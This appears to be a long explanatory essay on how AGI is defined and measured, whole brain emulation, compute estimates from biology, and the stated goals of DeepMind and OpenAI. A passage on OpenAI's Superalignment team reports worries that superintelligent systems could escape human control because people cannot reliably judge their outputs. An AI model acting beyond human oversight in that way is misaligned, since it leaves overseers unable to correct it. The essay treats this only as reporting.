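Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". On their scale, a weak form of AGI already existed, but most people who ask when AGI will arrive mean something more capable.

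The words "skilled adult" matter because a system has to write working code to match the median adult who can program, but the median adult can't program at all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the Competent level. But it later describes the standard as the median individual among today's humans, which is a much lower bar for any task that takes training.

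Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to be more exact in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test this, they borrowed a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and chose ten areas from it. Each is worth 10 per cent:

- general knowledge
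- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving what is in long-term memory
- vision
- hearing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are more useful for showing how the measure works than what AI can do now.

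GPT-5's 57 per cent included 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The method is good at exposing such gaps, which an average over school subjects would hide. But the total doesn't mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to general intelligence, because the equal weights are a convention, and nothing in the theory implies that ten points for memory are as easy to gain as ten for mathematics.

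### Measuring by goals and environments

Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, wanted a definition that didn't mention humans at all. He and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, published one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal version, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

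The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing an action after any history of observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment. It determines what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it gets, so it includes the goal as well as the surroundings.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total reward between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
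- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, a light flashes red or green, and the agent earns reward by pressing a button when it is green. In the second, the agent must press when the colour differs from that of two flashes earlier. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist performs perfectly in the first environment and earns nothing in the second. A generalist spends some time working out the rules and earns 0.8 in each.

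| Agent | First game | Second game | Υ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.03125 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.03125 × 0.8 = 0.025 | 0.225 |

The specialist scores higher, which is surprising for a measure of general intelligence. With only two environments, the simple one determines most of the score. The full formula includes infinitely many environments, and an agent that can do only one thing fails in nearly all of them.

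A second, harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify. In a language where the first game takes 4 bits and the second takes 3, the weights are 1/16 and 1/8. The specialist then gets 0.0625 and the generalist 0.15, so their order reverses. Changing the language can change any program's length only by a limited amount, but that can be enough to reorder the agents one cares about. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system.

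Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, therefore say that they don't use the score literally. They use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum on which the human level is an unremarkable point. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, is at the top, with the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. They place superintelligence between the human level and AIXI. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This is a stricter requirement than Good's, whose ultraintelligent machine had only to surpass any individual.

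Of these definitions, this one differs most from the 1955 proposal, which took its list of abilities from people. It also makes superintelligence a matter of degree, so a researcher who adopts it has no particular reason to treat human-level intelligence as the final goal.

### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system that has no body but can do any desk job better than 70 per cent of the people who do it. It can't form new long-term memories, so it relies on notes it looks up each morning. By a rough count, nine of Nilsson's 22 jobs are desk jobs. Suppose desk jobs make up the same share of all occupations but earn 60 per cent of all wages, and that the system gets full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues for everything except storing memories.

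| Definition | Result | Is it AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nilsson's employment test | 9 of 22 jobs, or 41 per cent | Partly |
| Most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 41 per cent of occupations | No |
| Most economically valuable work (Sarma and colleagues) | 60 per cent, counting by wages | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Better than the median skilled adult | Yes, at the Competent level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90 per cent | No |
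| Legg and Hutter | A number that nobody can calculate | The formula has no threshold |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks that matter, so a strict examiner might refuse the Competent level to a system that forgets everything overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case, and warn that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no memory would have a kind of amnesia. Theirs seems to me the most sensible verdict in the table, though it might not matter to an employer who wanted a paralegal.

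Wording has a similar effect on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year gap can't be explained by the need for economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. The respondents gave a much later date for nearly the same achievement when the question described it as a set of occupations rather than a set of tasks.

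## Building general AI directly or emulating a brain

A machine could meet any of these definitions whether its makers programmed it, trained it or copied it from somebody's brain. Copying is attractive because a brain is a general intelligence that already works. Turing had compared modelling nerves to building cars that walk on legs, and Good had worked out what a brain's worth of artificial neurons would cost, but neither explained how to get a particular brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to explain this in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

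### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

The roadmap starts with scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's participants thought each point in the images should cover no more than 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains roughly 10^21 blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the images would fill about a billion one-terabyte disks.

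Software then has to turn the images into a model. It must correct for distorted slices, follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses, and use the appearance of each cell and synapse to estimate how it behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a list of neurons and connections, with a few numbers for each connection, would take 8,000 terabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the raw image data.

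Finally, a computer runs the model, updating the state of every neuron many times a second using rules that neuroscientists have worked out for the brain's parts. It also simulates a body and some surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and move. Simulating the body and surroundings should take only a small fraction of the computing.

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator that lets a laptop run games for an old console reproduces how the console's processor handled each instruction, but not the voltages in its chips. A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, only has to produce similar results and may get them in some other way. Their plan assumes that brains also have a level below which a modeller can ignore the details. They call this scale separation and admit that emulation would be infeasible without it. Turbulent fluids, for example, lack it, so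 nobody can predict their large movements without also simulating the small ones.

One suggested test of brain emulation is to train an animal such as a snail, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers the training. For human emulations, the standard depends on the purpose. An emulation that behaves and learns as people generally do would already be general AI. One that keeps a particular person's memories is harder to make, and matters mostly to people who hope to live on as software.

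### How much detail

Nobody knew in 2008 which level of detail would be enough, so the roadmap estimates the requirements for eleven levels. These are five of them:

| Level | What the model includes | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron, its connections and when it fires | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
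| Electrophysiology | Currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | Position and movement of every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

The 10^18 figure appears to be a mistake. The roadmap's assumptions of 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 steps a second give 10^19. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to be between the spiking network and the metabolome, so their views on how much computing an emulation needs differed by a factor of about a million.

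The earlier date in each row assumes that computing gets cheaper at the rate it had for supercomputers, and the later date assumes the slower rate for ordinary machines. All the dates cover hardware alone. The fastest supercomputer reached 10^18 operations a second in 2022, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody had a scanned human brain to run on it.

### Porting software that nobody understands

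The economist Robin Hanson thought that emulation might arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) pointed out that computers could become as powerful as the brain well before anyone knew how to write software as good as the brain's. Neuroscientists might also learn how small units such as synapses and cells respond to one another while still knowing little about how the brain works on a larger scale. With a good enough scan of a brain, they could connect models of these units in the same way as the originals. He compared this to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the program's language can do without understanding how the program works.

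On this view, emulation needs better microscopes, faster computers and much laboratory work, while building AI directly needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Sandberg and Bostrom saw a related advantage in emulation's well-defined goal. A laboratory can measure how much brain tissue it scans in a year and work out how much is left, but AI research had no comparable measure of progress.

In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson estimated how long building general AI directly might take. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their part of AI had come towards human-level ability in the last twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, getting all the way to human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years. The estimate depends on the researchers knowing how much progress is needed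 in total. It also assumes that progress stays steady, which language models soon showed to be wrong.

Hanson's 1994 argument is more careful than this forecast because it concerns what would follow if AI turned out to be hard. But its comparison with porting software is weak. The lines of an ordinary program stay the same while it runs, whereas synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear, and sleep, hormones and drugs affect how they do so. Someone copying a brain therefore has to know how its parts change as well as what they do at a given moment, which requires a good deal of theory after all.

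Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible in the first place:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using the capacity. "Before long" means within centuries.

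Critics have attacked each premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied the first, arguing from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Dreyfus attacked the second, denying that a computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that both still allow the brain to be some kind of mechanism, so people could build an artificial system of that kind instead. John Searle objected to the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave like a person and yet understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That is reasonable here, since an unconscious machine that did everything people do would change the world just as much.

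The second premise remains the most doubtful, even allowing centuries, because it depends on scale separation or an enormous amount of computing. Chalmers also argued that making an emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Emulated people could run on faster computers or work together in large groups, but getting well beyond human intelligence would still require another method.

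### If evolution could do it

Supporters of building general AI directly also argue from the brain, but they point to how it evolved rather than how it is wired. Chalmers, for example, argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to get machines that keep improving themselves.

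Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the steps more fully:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The third step needs separate support. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, but evolution acted on a planet full of animals for a billion years. Anyone confident that clever engineers will make up for this needs evidence about engineers. Someone confident enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument at all, because such engineers could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution to solve.

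A second version of the argument avoids this by proposing to run evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost from the number of neurons in all living animals. They count about 10^24 in insects and allow ten times as many for all animals together, which makes 10^25. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, so the sum is:

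10^25 neurons × 1,000 operations × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

More detailed models could raise the estimate to 10^44, and models that treat groups of neurons as single units could lower it to 10^34. The paper gives 10^31 as its lowest figure, which doesn't match its assumptions. The fastest computer at the time reached 10^16. If computers kept improving tenfold every 6.7 years, they would be about 10^15 times faster after a century, but still a thousand times too slow for the least demanding version.

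Engineers simulating evolution could skip the immune system, start from organisms that already had nerves, and select for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom think such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and see no good way to choose between these numbers. The project looks easy if the factor is 10²⁵ but is hopeless for the foreseeable future if it is 10⁵.

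### Octopuses, crows and luck

Shulman and Bostrom show that the second step, that intelligence was not hard for evolution, does not follow from the fact that people exist. Two possible universes could each have a trillion planets with life. In one, half of those planets produce an intelligent species. In the other, only one does, through extraordinary luck. In both, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so our own existence would look the same either way. This problem is known as an observation selection effect.

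Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should think of themselves as a random draw from all observers. Every observer in both universes comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that we do too favours neither universe. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first universe has 500 billion times as many intelligent species as the second, so if the species are equally numerous, its odds relative to the second rise by a factor of 500 billion.

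The self-indication assumption therefore preserves the evolutionary argument, but it can also outweigh very strong evidence to the contrary. Suppose that, on the hard hypothesis, each planet has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of producing intelligence, and that fossils and genetics favour this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves more easily than the hypothesis implies. It seems wrong for a philosophical principle to outweigh almost any possible evidence, so it is better not to let the case for AI depend on it.

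Intelligence also evolved, to some extent, in animals that aren't our ancestors, though our existence didn't require it to. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So the evolution of a worm into an animal that can learn and use tools probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

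Luck could still have played a part at two stages. One is before the worm evolved, since these animals all inherited neurons from the same source. The other is between the intelligence of crows and that of people, because no other line of animals has got as far as ours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should raise confidence in human-level AI but can't exclude the possibility that intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve.

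### Aeroplanes and half-finished maps

In 1976 Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. People who favour direct construction often add that aeroplanes don't have feathers or flap their wings. Engineers worked out what keeps a wing in the air and used propellers to keep it there.

The comparison with flight supports two claims, that brains prove intelligence is possible and that a machine can do what nature does by a different method. It doesn't help predict when general AI will be built, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before the first airplane flew in 1903. Flight may also be a misleadingly simple case, because lift depends on a few physical principles that engineers can test in a wind tunnel, whereas intelligence could depend on hundreds of unrelated tricks. The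 Wright brothers also did learn from birds. Wilbur got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching how buzzards kept their balance.

Research meant for emulation might lead to direct construction first. To emulate a brain, neuroscientists have to find out what its parts do, and some of what they find should be useful in a machine that isn't a copy. Such a machine could be ready sooner because it doesn't need to reproduce every synapse accurately. Sandberg and Bostrom listed brain-inspired engineering among the benefits of partial results. Some neuroscientists still hope for this. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026), Carlos Ribeiro, who helped make the map, says the fly's wiring could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems.

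A map of a brain's parts may not reveal the principles by which it works. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful working model of the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves thought it entirely possible to know every component of a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared both paths with three others: improving human biology, connecting brains to computers, and organising people into better networks. He thought that emulation depended less on theoretical insight than AI did, and more on technology. People would have plenty of warning before emulation arrived, because they could see what equipment was missing. He did not expect it in the following fifteen years or so. He considered direct construction less predictable, because it might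 need very many more ideas or only one or two, which somebody could have at any time. He also worried that a push towards emulation would instead produce brain-inspired AI, based on parts of the brain that its designers didn't properly understand.

This comparison has aged well. Emulation did not arrive early, and AI surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it.

### The brain as a yardstick

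A person can reject emulation completely and still use the brain to estimate how powerful a computer has to be. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) ranked robots against animals and compared the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates. He expected computing power to increase a thousandfold within the decade, making reptile-like abilities possible.

Moravec's best-known estimate, from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job takes 1 million × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 and rounding up gives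 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec was therefore estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job by an engineer's methods, regardless of how neurons do it. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per gram as the retina.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy used figures like this to estimate the cost of training a system instead of running one. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of her anchors is the total computing that a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the conversion is simple:

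| Estimate of the brain's computing | Operations per second | Total in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Cotra's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network (corrected) | 10^19 | 10^28 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10^31 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates. That is 200 times as much computation as a human upbringing by the first row of the table, but 500,000 times too little to match one by the last row.

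Cotra gave little weight to this anchor, because neural networks learn from experience less efficiently than children do. Her largest anchor was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, at the corrected rate of 10^34 operations per second for a year, comes to a similar total. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which assume a network about as large as the brain and use existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. Combining all the anchors, she got a median date of about 2050.

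Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the method had never worked. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that a machine that works differently from the brain will use different amounts of everything, including computing. The amount of computing it needs depends on what its designers know, so it can't be worked out from biology.

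Moravec's record supports the objection. In 1988, using a slightly lower estimate of 10^13 operations a second, he expected a supercomputer to match the brain before 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in 2002 and 10^14 by 2005, and no general AI followed. But Yudkowsky's argument goes too far if it means that the figures are useless. If a brain can do its work with a certain amount of computing, then some machine could as well, so a good estimate gives an upper limit on what the best possible design needs. The Dartmouth group had half hoped that the IBM 701 was nearly big enough, and such an estimate makes that unlikely. It can't predict when general AI will arrive, because nobody knows how far above or below that limit the first successful design will be.

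### Where emulation stands

Brain mapping has improved much faster than modelling. The first map of the worm's neurons and their connections, known as a connectome, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, Google and its partners published a connectome of the male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date.

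| Animal | Neurons | Connectomes | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten, complete | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 (female brain) to 166,000 (male brain and nerve cord) | Complete for both sexes | Activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | Some eye movements and responses to motion |
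| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent | Cortex with largely inferred connections |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent | Tests of whether computers can cope with the scale |

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The company called the fly an upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* explains that the fly's brain relies on a model Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, and that Eon's contribution was to connect that model to a simulated body.

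A connectome leaves out much of the information the 2024 model needed. Each neuron in the model adds up its input, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. Another program predicted from the images whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure them all.

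Even so, the model made testable predictions. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They then tested predictions by using light to activate the corresponding cells in living flies, and found that some were right and others were wrong. That is an achievement for such a simple model, but the model is far from a copy of any one fly. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, published in the magazine Asterisk, proposes a tougher standard: a simulated worm must react as a real one would when poked or exposed to light, and must keep behaving like a real worm over time.

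Nothing meets this standard yet. The most advanced worm model can crawl, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, notes that it can't learn because its synapses never change. According to the memo, the critical uncertainty is the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Imaging a synapse clearly enough destroys the brain, so nobody can observe the same synapse at that resolution before and after an animal learns something. Recordings of activity are also incomplete, covering about half of the worm's neurons and 80 per cent of the zebrafish larva's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

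The largest brain models are also the least like emulations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation's builders drew on databases about mouse brains in general, so it models the species and preserves nothing that any particular mouse learned.

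Forecasts still put human brain emulation at the middle of the century or later. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance of it before 2064 if emulation is feasible. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, expects it within the next few decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he estimates that just mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, which makes Eon's plan to emulate one within two years look very optimistic. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain. According to the 2026 memo, scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of machine time, though newer methods that expand the tissue might reduce this to 16,000. Running the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

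Stanford University plans to collect brain data for five years and train a model on them to reproduce what the brain does, rather than reconstruct the brain's parts. Language models do something similar with what people write. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Stanford project is feasible or useful.

### Neither copied nor written by hand

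Language models count as direct construction because their developers did not scan a brain, and no model reproduces the wiring of any person's neurons. This settles one part of the argument, since people got machines to converse, write programs and prove theorems without emulating a brain.

Language models owe more to brains than aeroplanes owe to birds. Their artificial neurons descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model by way of Rosenblatt's perceptron, although much has changed since. The usual training method adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way. The models' larger debt is to the human text they learn to predict, which is also a product of brains.

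Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary to explain why training a model on people's writing isn't emulation. A model trained on someone's diary could imitate its style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. The text of the whole internet contains vastly more, but it comes from many millions of people, and a model trained on it isn't a copy of any of them.

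The success of language models therefore supports the evolutionary argument less than it seems to. Training them took perhaps a quadrillionth of the computing that Cotra attributed to evolution, which suggests that engineers can avoid an enormous amount of searching. Some of that saving came from better methods and some from training on human writing, which would not exist if evolution had not already produced intelligent people. Nobody knows how much each contributed.

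Hanson got the order wrong, since AI now does a great deal of human work and emulation has barely reached the level of a fly. But he was right about one of his main ideas, that people might obtain human-level software without understanding how it works. He thought they would have to copy it from a brain, but training gave them another way. In 2010, Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes and doubted that programming an AI by hand would succeed.

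Developers of language models took neither of the routes Rochester described in 1955, which were to first discover how the brain has ideas or to write down a method for having them. This would have surprised McCarthy, Newell and Simon more than Rochester, because all three expected researchers to work out the methods of thought and put them into programs. Turing's child machine and Good's neural net come closer to language models, since both were supposed to learn most of what they knew. But both depended on a teacher, and neither Turing nor Good suggested giving them a large part of everything people had written.

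## The goals AI companies state, and how far the 1955 aims have been met

DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that now train the largest language models, set out to build human-level AI years before anyone knew how well language models would work. Their founders put their aims in writing, as McCarthy and colleagues had in 1955. Since 2023, several companies have named a more ambitious goal, superintelligence.

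### DeepMind's two steps

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis later said in a conversation at Stanford that "by solve intelligence, we meant build AGI" (McDowell 2026). By "everything else" he mainly meant the big questions in science and medicine. This target was more definite than the Dartmouth group's, since Hassabis wanted one general system and already knew what he wanted to use it for.

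Hassabis had taken a doctorate in neuroscience to prepare, but he did not plan to copy a brain. In an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said he was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in how neurons and synapses carry them out. He thought whole brain emulation was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. In a San Francisco talk that August, described in Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he rejected both writing down all the rules of thought and reproducing the brain's physical networks. He compared the second approach to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Excel works.

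DeepMind started with Atari video games. Its program received about 20,000 pixels from the screen, but no information about where the ball was or how fast it moved. It had to learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For months it lost every game of Pong 21–0. Then it won a point, and before long it was winning games. Reinforcement learning resembles Turing's pleasure and pain signals more than anything in a map of the brain. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the only scientific surprise of the next fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, could learn language from the internet without acting in the world.

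In 2010 Legg expected AGI in 20 years, and Hassabis has called this roughly on track, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Hassabis's own forecasts have changed a good deal. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists his forecasts as five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October.

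Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, can both expect AGI by 2030 and mean very different systems by the term. In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the ability to invent a theory of physics or a new genre of art, and physical skills as well (transcribed in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", according to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, 2026), in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 must derive general relativity. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, require only the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

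When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement about who would control AGI. An anonymous source told Hodson that it gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred to develop AGI in an international research centre like CERN, even if it took ten years longer. He thinks competition has instead created a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that takes extra time over safety falls behind those that don't.

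### OpenAI changes its target

OpenAI (2015) did not use the term AGI when it announced itself as a non-profit. Its founders expected AI's limits to shrink until, "in the extreme case", it reached human performance on virtually every intellectual task, which they called human-level AI. They gave no date because AI had surprised people before, for example when chess programs succeeded mainly by search. They preferred deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to writing a new algorithm for each problem.

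OpenAI also said in its announcement that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". This small change removes the condition that distribution be safe.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI planned to build such systems itself, on a timeline it called uncertain, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to do so. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Hassabis's October 2026 forecast comes close to that condition,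 though OpenAI would also have to decide whether to believe the forecast and whether DeepMind was such a project.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. The usual method of controlling models relied on people judging their answers, which people could not do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders had left.

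In January 2025 superintelligence went from something to prepare for to something to build. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and was beginning to aim beyond it at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He expected superintelligent tools to speed up science enormously, but didn't define superintelligence or say how to tell when OpenAI had succeeded. By the end of that year, according to the interviewer in Marcus's transcript, he wished everybody would agree that AI had "whooshed by AGI". Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term.

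OpenAI's language had shifted again by 2026. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) used the term AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and dropped the promise to stop competing. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online interpreted the new principles as less about AGI and more about power. That is true of the April text, but AGI was back among the company's main goals six weeks later.

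Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed three goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They thought that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers might do a significant fraction of the company's research. They wrote that the systems would have to remain under human control and that an international body should be able to slow development when necessary. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, which is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's charter, because the charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work.

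Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts money because its promises lie too far in the future for anyone to check. OpenAI's research goal is an exception because it had a deadline and a definition. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first stage, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself decided whether it had met the deadline and the definition.

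### Writing AGI into a contract

A vague definition of AGI can cause trouble in a contract, even if it suits a mission statement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so there had to be a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to settle this.

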